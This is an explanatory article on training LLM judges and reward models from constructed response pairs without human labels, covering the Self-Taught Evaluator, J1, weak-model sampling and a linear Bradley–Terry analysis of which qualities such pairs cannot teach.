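# What Judges Trained on Constructed Response Pairs Cannot Learn to Assess

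## How response pairs are built without human labels

A judge is a language model that reads a prompt and one or more responses to it and gives a verdict on their quality, often after written reasoning. Developers usually train one by showing people pairs of responses, recording which response they prefer, and fitting the model to their choices. Since 2024, several groups have instead trained judges on constructed pairs, in which two responses to the same prompt are labeled better and worse based on how they were produced, with no person comparing them. For instance, a model may have damaged the worse response on purpose, or a weaker model may have written it. Judges trained this way learn to catch many kinds of error. Tone, the right amount of caution, small differences in helpfulness, questions of taste and the choice between two good answers are harder to build into such pairs, mostly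 because of how the pairs are made.

### Judges, reward models and human labels

A reward model is similar to a judge. It gives a response a quality score, which developers use to train other models or to select the best of several outputs. Judges can do this too. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that judges now score popular benchmarks, supply the reward when developers tune a model on preferences, and check candidate answers while a model is in use. If a judge's verdicts don't reflect some kind of quality, training a model on them doesn't reward that quality.

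Reward models usually learn from pairs using the Bradley–Terry model, which converts the difference between two responses' scores into the probability that a rater prefers one over the other: P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B))), where s_A and s_B are the scores. If A scores one point above B, the predicted probability that the rater prefers A is 73%. Training adjusts the scores so that the model predicts a preference for the responses labeled "better", and it works the same way whether the labels come from people or from a rule.

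Human labels are expensive. OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early model tuned on human preferences, needed 33,000 human comparisons, which *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2023) cites as a reason to look for a cheaper method. Annotators for programming and mathematics must also be experts. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) adds that labels become outdated because they compare older models' responses, and as newer models write better responses, the mistakes those comparisons cover matter less.

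A strong model can do the labelling instead, but that also costs money. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) estimates that having GPT-4o annotate one large open dataset, built from 271,000 prompts, costs about $10,000. The labels still depend indirectly on human judgement, since models such as GPT and Claude themselves rely on a lot of human annotation, as *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out.

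### The Self-Taught Evaluator, step by step

In August 2024, Wang and colleagues at Meta published the procedure that later judges of this kind are based on. They called the resulting judge the Self-Taught Evaluator.

The researchers began with WildChat, a large collection of prompts that real users had typed to a chatbot. A language model sorted the prompts into categories such as coding, creative writing and reasoning, and the researchers kept 20,582 reasoning prompts because they expected these to be hard. They used a model called Mixtral as the generator, the model that writes the responses in a constructed pair. Its ordinary answer to each prompt became the better response. For the worse response, they asked Mixtral to write a modified prompt that was "highly relevant but not semantically identical" to the original, and then to write a high-quality answer to the modified prompt. They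 labeled this second answer "worse" because they expected it not to properly address the original prompt, but no one checked the pair to confirm this.

The next step produced written judgments, because the pairs alone don't teach a model to reason about quality. A model read the prompt and both responses, in random order, and wrote its reasoning and a verdict. It did this fifteen times per pair. The group randomly kept one judgment whose verdict matched the label, and dropped the pair if none matched. They also balanced the set so that "A is better" and "B is better" appeared equally often, since judges tend to favour one position over the other.

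In the last step, the group fine-tuned the seed model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, training it further to write the surviving judgments. Mixtral supplied the judgments for the first round. In each later round, the judge from the previous round wrote them, and the group fine-tuned the original seed model again on the new judgments. After five rounds, accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for judges and reward models, had risen from 75.4 to 88.3.

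The method depends on its seed model more than the name "self-taught" suggests. Wang and colleagues say in their limitations section that the seed model must already give reasonable evaluations and fit human preferences fairly well. Some of the finished judge's knowledge of quality therefore comes from the seed model, before it is trained on any constructed pairs.

### One pair, worked through

The paper prints one training example in full. The user's prompt is "difference in percentage between 16200 and 12000". The first response gives the percentage difference as approximately 35% and shows the working (16,200 minus 12,000 is 4,200, and 4,200 divided by 12,000 is 0.35). The second response gives the percentage increase from 12,000 to 16,200 as approximately 35%, with the same working. The paper doesn't include the modified prompt, but it presumably asked for the percentage increase, given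 the wording of the second response.

The first response is labeled as better because the pair was constructed that way. The sampled judgment scores both responses on five written criteria. Both get full marks for accuracy, relevance, clarity and use of the formula. On the last criterion, "contextual understanding", the first gets four out of five and the second gets three. The reason given is that "percentage difference" is the more specific term. The verdict favors the first response, which matches the label, so the judgment goes into the training set and the next judge learns to reason this way.

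The second response has no obvious flaw, since it uses the same method as the first and gets the same number. Under one common convention, "percentage difference" means the gap divided by the average of the two numbers, which here gives about 30%. By that definition, the response labeled "worse" is more accurate, because 35% is the correct figure for an increase from 12,000. The modified prompt was too close to the original to make the answer worse, but the procedure labeled it worse anyway. The filter on judgments did not catch this because it only checks whether a model can be brought to agree with the label, and in fifteen attempts a model will often find some reason to. Wang and colleagues chose this pair as an illustration, and one pair cannot show how common the problem is, but it does show that the procedure has no step that would catch it.

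### Direct corruption

Answering a modified prompt is one form of corruption, which means making the worse response by damaging a good one or by having a model answer badly or off target. The more obvious form is to ask for a bad answer directly. Wang and colleagues tried this on the same prompts and got a somewhat weaker judge, which scored 80.7 on RewardBench, compared with 83.8 when they used modified prompts.

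Lin and colleagues trained a judge for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They had the model write descriptions of a picture, then made worse versions by having it rewrite some of them with errors while keeping style, structure and length the same. In their example, the original describes a busy downtown area with glass skyscrapers of 40 to 50 storeys in afternoon sunlight, and the altered version describes a quiet suburb with brick colonial buildings of 10 to 15 storeys in evening moonlight. For questions with a short answer, they sampled the model sixteen times. If at least five samples agreed on the most common answer, they treated it as the better one and paired it with a different answer.

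Lin and colleagues state an "underlying assumption" that, although they cannot verify whether a description is accurate, adding errors to it reliably makes it worse. The assumption seems safe enough for a skyline, but it is less safe where the original description was already wrong, since changing a false detail can make it true. Lin and colleagues also acknowledge that the most common answer can be wrong, especially on questions that are hard for the model.

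Corrupting a correct response gives a more certain label when the response is code, because the software's specification determines that the result is worse. Xu and colleagues took correct function calls, the structured commands a model uses to operate other software, and had a program insert a wrong data type, an extra argument or a syntax error. For mathematics and other questions with a known answer, they sampled up to twenty responses each from a range of models and sorted them into right and wrong. But 1.4 million of their 2.5 million training examples came from existing datasets labelled by people or strong models, so their judges' performance doesn't isolate the effect of constructed pairs.

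In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a judge, also called J1, on 22,000 constructed pairs and no other data. About 17,000 were built from WildChat prompts with the modified-prompt method, and the other 5,000 pair a right answer to a mathematics problem with a wrong one. An earlier judge, EvalPlanner, had used the same pairs. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many judgments and training strengthens those that earn a reward. Verdicts earned a reward by matching the label, and usually they had to match it with the two responses in either order. Whitehouse and colleagues therefore call the task "verifiable", even for chat prompts that have no correct answer. For those prompts, a reward shows only that the verdict matches the label set by the construction, not that a careful reader would agree with it.

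### Weak-model sampling

The remaining method, weak-model sampling, uses a stronger model's response as the better one and a weaker model's response as the worse one, without altering either. Kim and colleagues used it in 2023, before the Self-Taught Evaluator, to train a reward model. They generated responses to each query with five combinations of model and prompt, then ranked them by a rule of thumb based on the model's size and the number and quality of sample conversations in its prompt. They turned this ranking into pairs.

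The researchers write that "our assumptions are often wrong", so they used two filters. One removed evasive answers and many of the pairs whose better response was suspiciously short. The other kept only the pairs on which a second reward model, trained on votes from a question-and-answer website, agreed with the rule about which response was better. Without the first filter, accuracy on a set of human preferences fell from 65.2% to 55.5%, below the 59.4% from always choosing the longer response. Size alone was also an unreliable guide to quality, even within one model family, since their smallest model with a carefully written prompt did better than their largest with an ordinary one.

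Later work on the method has mostly tuned chat models rather than judges, so it bears on judges only indirectly. Geng and colleagues paired responses from a 3-billion-parameter model with responses from a sibling half that size, and always labelled the larger model's response as better. These labels matched GPT-4o's on 80.5% of pairs, which is high for such a crude rule, and the chat model they tuned on the pairs performed as well as one tuned on far more expensive data. Some of the mismatches will be GPT-4o's mistakes, but Geng and colleagues accept that the smaller model's response is sometimes better.

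A less visible problem is that the two models differ in stylistic habits as well as in quality. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) calculate how well such a habit predicts the label. If the stronger model shows a stylistic feature in a share p of its responses and the weaker one in a share q, someone who looks only at that feature will guess the label correctly with probability ½ + ½|p − q|. For example, if the stronger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the weaker one in 40%, choosing by bullet points alone gets 70% of the labels right. In their experiments with one small chat model, training on judge-ranked pairs from several models raised the average benchmark score by 4.8 points, while training on pairs from two fixed models barely changed it. This conflicts with the good results of Geng and colleagues, perhaps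 because the two groups used different models. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open language model, combines pairs labelled by model size with pairs labelled by a GPT model, because the gains were complementary. It also reports a length bias in the unfiltered size-labelled pairs, a fifth of which had a "better" response that was longer by 564 tokens (word pieces) or more.

### The assumption behind the label

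All these methods set the label before anyone has read the responses. The developer assumes that an operation, such as changing the prompt, inserting an error or switching to a smaller model, makes a response worse, and labels every pair as if this had been observed. Some developers do check. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (Zangooei, Robati Shirzad et al., 2026) contrasts its pairs with the "merely-degraded responses" of the Self-Taught Evaluator. Its method is to write a response that should flip the verdict on one stated criterion, and to accept it only if a separate model confirms the flip with the responses in both orders. This should catch a pair like the one about percentages, but it replaces the assumption with another model's judgment and requires a criterion that someone has already written down.

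The assumption is safer for some quality dimensions than for others. A quality dimension is the respect in which the two responses differ in quality, such as correctness, tone or caution. Four questions help judge how safe the assumption is for a given dimension.

A response pair can show a particular difference only if the generator can write both versions and is prompted to do so. Lin and colleagues never prompted their model for biased or toxic content, and their judge's safety score barely changed over four rounds of training, from 0.317 to 0.329. They think the missing content is the likely reason.

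The better answer to a sum is clear in advance, but the better level of caution isn't, because a warning that improves one answer is a nuisance in another. Neither adding nor removing a warning therefore makes a response worse every time. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, make a similar distinction between objective tasks, where the deciding criterion is obvious and the judge only has to apply it rigorously, and subjective ones, where the verdict can depend on which criteria the judge picks and how it weighs them. Their judges learn from human-labelled pairs that include the annotators' reasons, which constructed pairs lack.

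A constructed pair has one label, even when readers would disagree about which response is better. An altered fact makes a response worse for every reader, but shortening a response makes it worse for some and better for others, and the way the pair was built gives no basis for choosing whose preference the label should reflect.

The intended difference between two responses may be smaller than the noise. Some labels are wrong, and the responses also differ in unintended ways, such as length and formatting. A slightly kinder opening sentence is hard to detect when one response is several hundred tokens longer than the other. Adding more pairs averages out random label errors, but it doesn't average out a pattern in the generator's output that correlates with the label, because the new pairs contain it too.

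## What can and cannot be learned from a set of pairs

Adding more pairs doesn't help a judge if the two responses in every pair differ in the same respects. A short calculation that treats the judge as a weighted sum shows why. A language model is far more complicated, but the sum shows what a set of pairs leaves undetermined. Two groups of researchers have run relevant experiments, though both trained chat models, not judges.

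### The signal in one pair

Suppose a judge scores a response with a weighted sum of its features, w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …, written w·φ. Each feature φᵢ is a number for one property of the response, such as how correct or how warm it is, and wᵢ is its weight. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the gap between two responses' scores, which is w·Δφ, where Δφ is the better response's features minus the worse one's. Training adjusts the weights to make −log σ(w·Δφ) small across all the pairs, where σ is the function that turns a score gap into a probability.

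Anything the two responses share cancels out of Δφ. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) proves a simple case, that adding the same number of points to every response to a prompt changes no predicted preference. A score learned from pairs therefore has no natural zero, so it can rank two responses to the same prompt but can't show that either is good. For scores that are weighted sums, the statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the general rule that comparisons identify only the directions of the weights that affect differences in score.

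The rule follows from how training updates the weights. Each step adds η(1 − σ(w·Δφ))Δφ to w, where η is the step size. If a feature has the same value in both responses of every pair, its entry in Δφ is always zero, so this update never changes its weight, and the finished judge keeps the seed model's weight for that feature. Some training methods also shrink all weights slightly at each step, but that change doesn't depend on the quality of the responses.

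### Correctness and warmth

In a simple example, a seed model scores answers on correctness and warmth, each running from 0 to 1, with weights of 0.2 and 0.5. Its developers build pairs by inserting errors into good answers without changing the tone, so Δφ = (1, 0) every time. At the first step, w·Δφ is 0.2 and the predicted probability that the better response wins is 55%. With a step size of 1, the weights become (0.65, 0.5). Later steps keep raising the correctness weight, but the warmth weight stays at 0.5 however many such pairs the developers add. As the correctness weight grows, warmth matters less when one answer is more correct than the other. When two answers are equally correct, the difference in their scores still depends only on warmth, at the weight set by the seed model.

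Lin and colleagues altered picture descriptions to make pairs that were meant to have roughly the same style and length. Keeping these fixed stops the judge from learning that longer or plainer descriptions are better, but it also means the judge can't learn anything about style from the pairs.

Weak-model sampling creates a different problem, because a stronger model's answers tend to be better in several ways at once. Suppose Δφ = (0.6, 0.4) in every pair. Training then determines only 0.6w₁ + 0.4w₂, and many sets of weights give the same value. The table compares four sets of weights on two new answers, one warm but wrong, with features (0, 1), and one curt but half right, with features (0.5, 0).

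| Weights (correctness, warmth) | Score gap in every training pair | Score of the warm, wrong answer | Score of the curt, half-right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −0.2) | 0.52 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| (0.87, 0) | 0.52 | 0 | 0.43 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.52 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| (0, 1.3) | 0.52 | 1.3 | 0 |

All four fit the training pairs equally well, giving each label a probability of 63%. A judge whose weights start at zero can only move along (0.6, 0.4), so it ends up with those weights, which are also the smallest that produce this gap. It then scores the warm, wrong answer at 0.4 and the curt, half-right one at 0.3, although nothing in the training data favoured that ranking over the opposite one.

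A good seed model delays the error but doesn't always prevent it. Suppose the seed model's weights are (1, 0), so it scores answers on correctness alone. Each training step adds some multiple of (0.6, 0.4), and once these multiples total more than 5, the judge ranks the warm, wrong answer first. At that point it gives the training labels a probability of about 96%, which ordinary training could reach.

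More pairs that differ only in correctness would help less than expected, because weights of (0.6, 0.4) already rank those pairs correctly. The judge needs pairs in which the two features favor different responses. If the better response is curt and half-right and the worse one is warm and wrong, then Δφ = (0.5, −1). These weights score the better response 0.1 lower, so training has to change the balance between the weights. A developer can build such a pair only after deciding which response is better, and for many trade-offs that decision is the difficult part.

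Even without such conflicts, human labels contain some information about how much a difference matters to people, because the size of the majority varies. If 63% of raters choose one response, the Bradley–Terry model implies a score gap of about 0.5, and if 90% choose it, the gap is about 2.2. Constructed pairs lack this information because each gets the same label every time, whether the difference is trivial or serious.

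Warmth could also vary at random from pair to pair. Suppose the better response is always more correct, but is warmer by 0.5 in half the pairs and colder by 0.5 in the other half. A positive weight on warmth makes the second half harder to predict, and a negative weight makes the first half harder to predict, so training pulls the weight toward zero. The judge then learns that warmth doesn't matter. This may be worse than learning nothing about warmth, because it weakens whatever sense of warmth the seed model had. Human raters who cared about warmth would sometimes choose the warmer response over the more correct one, and their labels would keep the weight positive.

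### Why more pairs may not help

In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) work out how the choice of pairs limits what a model can learn. They study direct preference optimization (DPO), which tunes a chat model on pairs without a separate reward model. DPO uses the same Bradley–Terry formula and scores a response by how much more likely the tuned model is to write it than the original model was. Their labels come from people, so the results apply to constructed pairs only by analogy.

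*What Judges Trained on Constructed Response Pairs Cannot Learn to Assess* summarizes a set of pairs in a matrix, Σ, the average of ΔφΔφᵀ over all the pairs. The amount of information the pairs contain about any direction v in the space of weights is the average of (v·Δφ)². When every pair has Δφ = (0.6, 0.4), this is 0.52 along (0.6, 0.4) and zero along the perpendicular direction, which trades correctness against warmth. Doubling the number of such pairs changes neither figure.

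Small accidental variation helps only a little. If each Δφ strays from (0.6, 0.4) by 0.05 to one side or the other, the information about the trade-off rises from zero to 0.0025. This is about 1/200 of the information along the main direction, so estimating the trade-off as well as the main direction takes about 200 times as many human-labelled pairs.

Han and colleagues' main result is that the tuned model falls short of the best possible one by at most a constant times tr(IΣ⁻¹)/n, where n is the number of labelled pairs and I measures how strongly the model's behaviour depends on each direction. They also prove that no other way of learning from the same pairs does better on average by more than a constant factor. The guarantee requires some information in every direction that the candidate answers could reveal. When the candidates are near-duplicates, they note, some directions stay unlearnable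 "no matter how many comparisons we collect". They also used their formula to select half of 160,800 human-labelled pairs, and a chat model tuned on that half won more comparisons than one tuned on an arbitrary half.

Testing a judge on held-out pairs won't reveal a missing direction if those pairs were constructed the same way as the training pairs. The four sets of weights in the table would all score 100% on such a test. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (2024) formally separates predicting comparisons from recovering the weights. When the comparison answers contain no noise, a learner can efficiently learn to predict new comparisons of the kind it trained on. The known guarantee for recovering the weights from noisy answers requires a lower limit on the smallest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix, which means the data must vary enough in every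 direction.

### Where the linear picture fails

A pretrained judge has billions of parameters, most of which affect many kinds of verdict, and no separate weight for warmth. In Han and colleagues' version of the argument for such models, Δφ is the difference between the two responses' gradients. Each entry in a response's gradient records how its score would change if one parameter changed slightly. Two answers that a reader finds equally warm will still differ in many of these entries. Training on errors can therefore shift a judge's verdicts on warmth, although nothing in the pairs steers the shift in the right direction.

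The shift could help. A seed model, trained on a huge amount of text, may have a general sense of a good answer, in which correctness, clarity and tact tend to go together. If training on errors makes the judge rely more on that general sense, its verdicts on tact could improve even if no pair differs in tact. The linear picture excludes this possibility because it treats the features as unrelated.

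Judges that write out their reasoning can learn from the text of judgments as well as from the labels. Wang and colleagues trained the Self-Taught Evaluator to reproduce whole written judgments, and a judgment can discuss clarity or tone even when the pair differs only in relevance. Those remarks become training text as long as the final verdict matches the label. The judge may also pick up habits, such as checking claims one at a time, that help it assess qualities the pairs never varied. But the remarks about tone come from the model that wrote the judgment, and they were never checked against a label.

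A weighted sum also can't represent a quality like caution, where both too little and too much are bad, because increasing a feature always moves the score in the same direction. A language model can represent such a quality, but it still needs training pairs that show how much is best.

In each of these cases, the judge's information about the missing quality comes from the seed model or another model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested how long such inherited leanings last. Their evidence is indirect because they trained reward models on ordinary preference data, not constructed pairs. They built the reward models from two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same data and settings for both. They then had each reward model score every word or word piece in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such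 as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

The reward model built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher than the one built on Gemma did, and the Gemma one ranked words about relationships higher. Training on about 77,000 pairs narrowed the gap at first, but after about a third of the training, the rankings settled and the rest of the gap remained. In further runs, closing the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. When Christian and colleagues added reward models built on a third model, Qwen, the gap between these and the other two remained even at 100,000 pairs.

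The linear picture would explain this if few of the pairs set achievement against relationships, which seems likely for general chat data, although the researchers didn't check. Whitehouse and colleagues trained J1 on 22,000 constructed pairs, which were probably less varied than human preference data. If a quality doesn't vary in those pairs, J1's assessment of it may well stay close to the seed model's. The comparison with the reward models is loose, since J1 writes out its reasoning and learns by reinforcement learning, and they do neither.

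### What fixed labels teach a chat model

*DCRM* (Huang and Goyal, 2025) examines how the responses in a pair differ and what a model learns from those differences. Huang and Goyal used DPO to tune three small chat models on answers to 60,000 prompts, and built the pairs in three ways. For same-model pairs, a reward model picked the best and worst of five answers sampled from one model. For two-model pairs, the reward model chose between an answer from Gemma-2-9B and one from the weaker Mistral-7B. For fixed strong-over-weak pairs, or weak-model sampling, they kept the two-model answers but always labelled Gemma's as better.

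Huang and Goyal then showed GPT-4o-mini 200 pairs from each dataset and had it pick the three most prominent differences between the responses from a list and, where applicable, mark which response was better in that respect. A difference counted as desired if it concerned a relevant feature, such as correctness or helpfulness, and favoured the response labelled "better". They repeated the exercise to compare each tuned model's outputs with its outputs before tuning. The table below shows the results for LLaMA-2-7B. The last column gives its win rate against a GPT-4 model on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, where it scored 10.4% before tuning.

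| How the pairs were built | Desired differences in the training pairs | Desired differences in the tuned model's outputs | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, reward model's labels | 42% | 30% | 16.8% |
| Two models, reward model's labels | 40% | 29% | 11.5% |
| Two models, stronger always better | 36% | 19% | 9.0% |

The last two rows give the cleanest comparison because they use the same responses and differ only in the labels. The reward model preferred Gemma's answer in roughly 70% of these pairs, so the fixed rule contradicted it in about 30%. This disagreement cut the share of desired differences in the outputs by a third. The gaps among the training pairs are less certain. Each figure is based on 600 named differences, and by a rough calculation, a gap of six points is close to what chance could produce, while the gap of ten or eleven points in the outputs is well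 beyond that.

In the linear case, the labels matter so much because they set the sign of each feature difference, Δφ. If Gemma uses more emojis than Mistral and its answer is always labelled better, emojis enter Δφ with the same sign in every pair. If Mistral's answer is labelled better 30% of the time for reasons unrelated to emojis, the sign flips in those pairs, and the average difference falls to 40% of its former size (0.7 − 0.3). In same-model pairs, both answers reflect the same habits, so emojis are more common in the better answers only if the reward model rewards them.

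Huang and Goyal found this pattern in LLaMA-2's answers after tuning it on fixed strong-over-weak pairs. Five of the ten tokens whose frequency rose most were emoji tokens, and most of the others were formatting marks. Many of the same tokens were more common in Gemma's answers than in Mistral's. They saw a similar effect in mathematics when they paired human-written solutions with the model's own and always labelled the human ones as better. The tuned model produced more digits and repeated meaningless calculations, and its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 23.9% to 18.2%.

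They propose a score for choosing better pairs, also called DCRM, which divides a measure of desired difference by a measure of total difference:

DCRM = (σ(r) − 0.5) / (e + p + 1)

Here r is the gap between the two responses' scores from a reward model, e is the number of token edits needed to turn one response into the other, and p is the gap between their log-probabilities under the model before tuning. A pair scores high when its responses are close together but one is clearly better. Datasets with higher average scores tended to produce larger gains on AlpacaEval, with a correlation of 0.59, but the correlation was only 0.20 on MT-Bench, another chat benchmark. Closeness alone was not enough, and leaving r out and choosing the most similar responses lowered LLaMA-2's length-adjusted win rate from 22.4% to 14.8%. Zangooei and colleagues use a similar idea to build pairs for judges, changing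 the verdict on one criterion at a time.

DCRM is less useful for the qualities that constructed pairs tend to miss. Huang and Goyal's list of irrelevant features includes tone, politeness, friendliness, empathy, writing style and how certain a response sounds. Their instructions to GPT-4o-mini give tone and writing style as examples of differences that make neither response better. If one response breaks bad news more kindly than the other, the kindness is counted as noise. The results show that fixed labels teach stylistic habits in place of correctness and helpfulness, but they don't show whether any of the three methods can teach good judgement about tone. Selecting pairs by DCRM might remove useful examples, since a change of tone can require many edits and may raise the reward model's score only slightly.

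### Learning from weak answers

Geng and colleagues are more optimistic. Their delta learning hypothesis is that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even when it could write a better response than either. Their experiments also use DPO on chat models.

The simplest example concerns bold headings. Llama-3.2-3B originally wrote an average of 5.9 per answer. When the researchers tuned it to prefer responses with three headings over responses with two, the average rose to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. When they reversed the preference, the average fell to 1.1. When both responses had three headings, the average barely changed, from 5.9 to 6.1. Fine-tuning the model to imitate the three-heading responses, without a worse response for comparison, lowered the average to 4.4.

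The result for three headings against three matches the calculation's prediction for a feature that never differs. The jump to 81.1 is also consistent with the calculation, because the pairs favour more headings but set no upper limit. The researchers defined more headings as better, so they counted the jump as a success. The same behaviour would be a failure for a quality that has a best amount. A judge trained on such pairs would presumably give its highest scores to answers with far too many headings, though nobody has run that experiment. The fault would be hard to notice while the judge compared ordinary answers, but it would become serious once developers tuned a chat model to maximise the judge's scores.

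In their main experiment, Geng and colleagues used the size-labelled pairs described earlier to tune Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had not yet been through preference training, to prefer Qwen 2.5 3B's answers over Qwen 2.5 1.5B's. Its average over eleven benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. The official Tülu 3 recipe, which uses answers from models as large as 72 billion parameters and labels from GPT-4o, reached 63.0. Tülu-3-8B-SFT also improved when the preferred answers came from a model no better than itself. On GSM8K, it scored 76.0 before tuning, while Llama 3.2 3B scored 75.7. After it was tuned to prefer Llama 3.2 3B's answers over Llama 3.2 1B's, it scored 81.5.

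These gains show that a model can learn more from crude pairs than their quality suggests, but they don't contradict the limit, because the pairs did differ in the abilities that improved. When the researchers read some of the pairs, they found no single respect in which the larger model was always better. In some pairs only the larger model had the right answer, in others it gave more detail, and in others it showed its reasoning where the smaller model gave only an answer. A counterexample would be a model that improved in a respect in which the two responses never differed.

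The two Qwen models scored almost the same on PopQA, a test of factual recall (15.7 and 15.4), yet the tuned model rose from 29.6 to 31.7. It may have learned something general, such as giving its best answer more readily, which would fit the idea that a pretrained model's abilities are connected. But the gain is small, and two models with the same score can answer in very different ways. On HumanEval, a programming test, the larger Qwen model was clearly better (90.5 against 83.0), yet the tuned model fell slightly, from 86.2 to 84.4.

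Geng and colleagues also prove a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression, where a student learns to prefer one teacher's labels over those of a weaker teacher. Describe each model by a list of weights, scaled to length one for the teachers. On average, each step moves the student along θ_c − θ_r, the stronger teacher's weights minus the weaker one's. The student improves if

(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) − α₀N > 0

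where α_c, α_r and α₀ measure how closely the stronger teacher, the weaker teacher and the student match the ideal weights. The first term is the useful signal. N measures how far the difference between the teachers points in the same wrong direction as the student's own errors. With many features and randomly chosen teachers, N is usually close to zero. For a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of teacher pairs help once there are more than 2,000 features.

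The proof has the same limit as the two-feature example. Where the teachers' weights agree, θ_c − θ_r is zero and the student's weight doesn't change. The optimistic part depends on the teachers' errors being random, but real models have systematic habits, as the emojis show.

That may help explain why the two studies reach different conclusions about fixed labels. When Geng and colleagues replaced the size-based labels on their Qwen pairs with GPT-4o's, the benchmark average hardly changed (from 63.4 to 62.9). For Huang and Goyal, switching from fixed labels to a reward model's made a large difference. The two Qwen models belong to one family and probably share many stylistic habits, so most of those habits cancel, unlike those of Gemma and Mistral, which come from different companies. The two groups also used different tests, so this explanation is a guess.

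The size of the quality gap between the two responses also matters. Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen models, and had GPT-4o rate each model's answers from 1 to 5. The gains from tuning a chat model on these pairs grew with the gap between the two models' average ratings until it reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Tuning the chat model to prefer the 72-billion-parameter model's answers over those of the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made it worse. The researchers suspect a side effect of DPO, which lowered the probability of both responses in these pairs even though both were better than what the chat model could write. A judge doesn't learn to write the responses, so it might avoid this harm, but the small gap would still give it a weak training signal.

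The safety results show that training can weaken a quality when the labels favor the model that is worse at it. Qwen 2.5 3B is better than the 1.5B version on most tests but easier to jailbreak, meaning to trick into answering harmful requests. It averaged 57.6 on three tests of resistance, against 71.1 for the smaller model. Training on pairs that favored the 3B model's answers over the 1.5B model's cut the tuned model's resistance from 90.1 to 74.7. With pairs from the 1.5B and 0.5B models, where the larger one resists slightly better, the score fell only to 89.2.

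Geng and colleagues think the reversed difference explains the larger drop, but it can't be the whole explanation, because resistance also fell to 82.0 with Llama pairs in which the larger model was safer and to 79.1 with the official Tülu 3 data. They suspect that the prompts, which all these datasets share, are a cause because they may seldom bring out a difference in safety. If so, the tuned model could learn little from the pairs about resisting jailbreaks, whichever model wrote the better response, and tuning reduced some of the resistance it already had.

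## What one judge gained from constructed pairs

The Self-Taught Evaluator gives the most direct evidence on what a judge learns from constructed pairs. Wang and colleagues trained it only on such pairs and tested both the seed model and the finished judge on three benchmarks. Scores are percentages of pairs judged correctly, or of verdicts that match human verdicts.

| Test | Seed model | After five rounds | Change |
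|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, overall | 75.4 | 88.3 | +12.9 |
| RewardBench: Chat | 97.6 | 96.6 | −1.0 |
| RewardBench: Chat Hard | 58.9 | 84.2 | +25.3 |
| RewardBench: Safety | 69.2 | 91.5 | +22.3 |
| RewardBench: Reasoning | 78.5 | 81.0 | +2.5 |
| HelpSteer2 | 65.5 | 71.0 | +5.5 |
| MT-Bench | 77.8 | 78.9 | +1.1 |

The overall RewardBench gain is slightly overstated. The seed's score of 75.4 includes a fifth section of older preference data, which the judge's score of 88.3 excludes. Averaged over the same four categories, the seed scores 76.1, so the gain is 12.3 points, and nearly all of it comes from Chat Hard and Safety.

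HelpSteer2 and MT-Bench use people's ratings and votes, while most of RewardBench doesn't. The judge may therefore have learned mainly to pass tests that resemble its training data. Some of the detailed results support this explanation, but the Safety score is hard to reconcile with it.

### The make-up of RewardBench

In *RewardBench*, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) set out to collect pairs in which one response is better for a checkable reason, such as a bug or a false fact in the other. They note that accuracy on older sets of human preferences tops out at 60 to 70% because annotators disagree. They gathered 2,985 pairs, mostly by semi-automatic methods, and then checked them by hand.

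Developers use many of these same methods to build training pairs. Most of the 358 Chat pairs set a stronger model's answer against a weaker one's, such as an answer from GPT-4 Turbo against one from Alpaca 7B, a small early chat model. The 1,431 Reasoning pairs set correct code against buggy code, and reference solutions to mathematics problems against models' wrong solutions. In most of the 740 Safety pairs, the better response refuses a harmful request and the worse one complies. The other 250 use harmless prompts that contain alarming words, and the better response answers them.

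Chat Hard has 456 pairs. In 226 of them, the worse response answers a similar but different prompt, which is also how Wang and colleagues made their training pairs. The seed model chose correctly in only 32.5% of one group of 134 such pairs and 57.6% of the other 92. In the first group it did well below chance, usually picking the answer to the wrong prompt. The two groups account for about 70% of its mistakes on Chat Hard. If training had corrected every other mistake and none of these, the score would have risen by 12.7 points. At least 12.6 points of the actual 25.3-point gain must therefore come from pairs built like the training data.

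The judge clearly got better at noticing when a response answers the wrong question, which is a useful skill. But Wang and colleagues also trained judges from the same seed model on other data, and those results show that the resemblance can't explain the whole gain. The table gives RewardBench scores after one round of training.

| Training data | Overall | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
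| None (seed model) | 75.4 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 |
| Modified prompts, reasoning | 83.5 | 70.6 | 84.2 | 81.6 |
| Modified prompts, coding | 79.4 | 55.9 | 85.3 | 79.7 |
| Right and wrong answers to school mathematics | 79.3 | 58.8 | 79.4 | 83.0 |
| Human choices of the less harmful response | 79.6 | 55.4 | 87.0 | 78.8 |
| Human ratings from HelpSteer2 | 85.6 | 70.0 | 88.8 | 86.7 |

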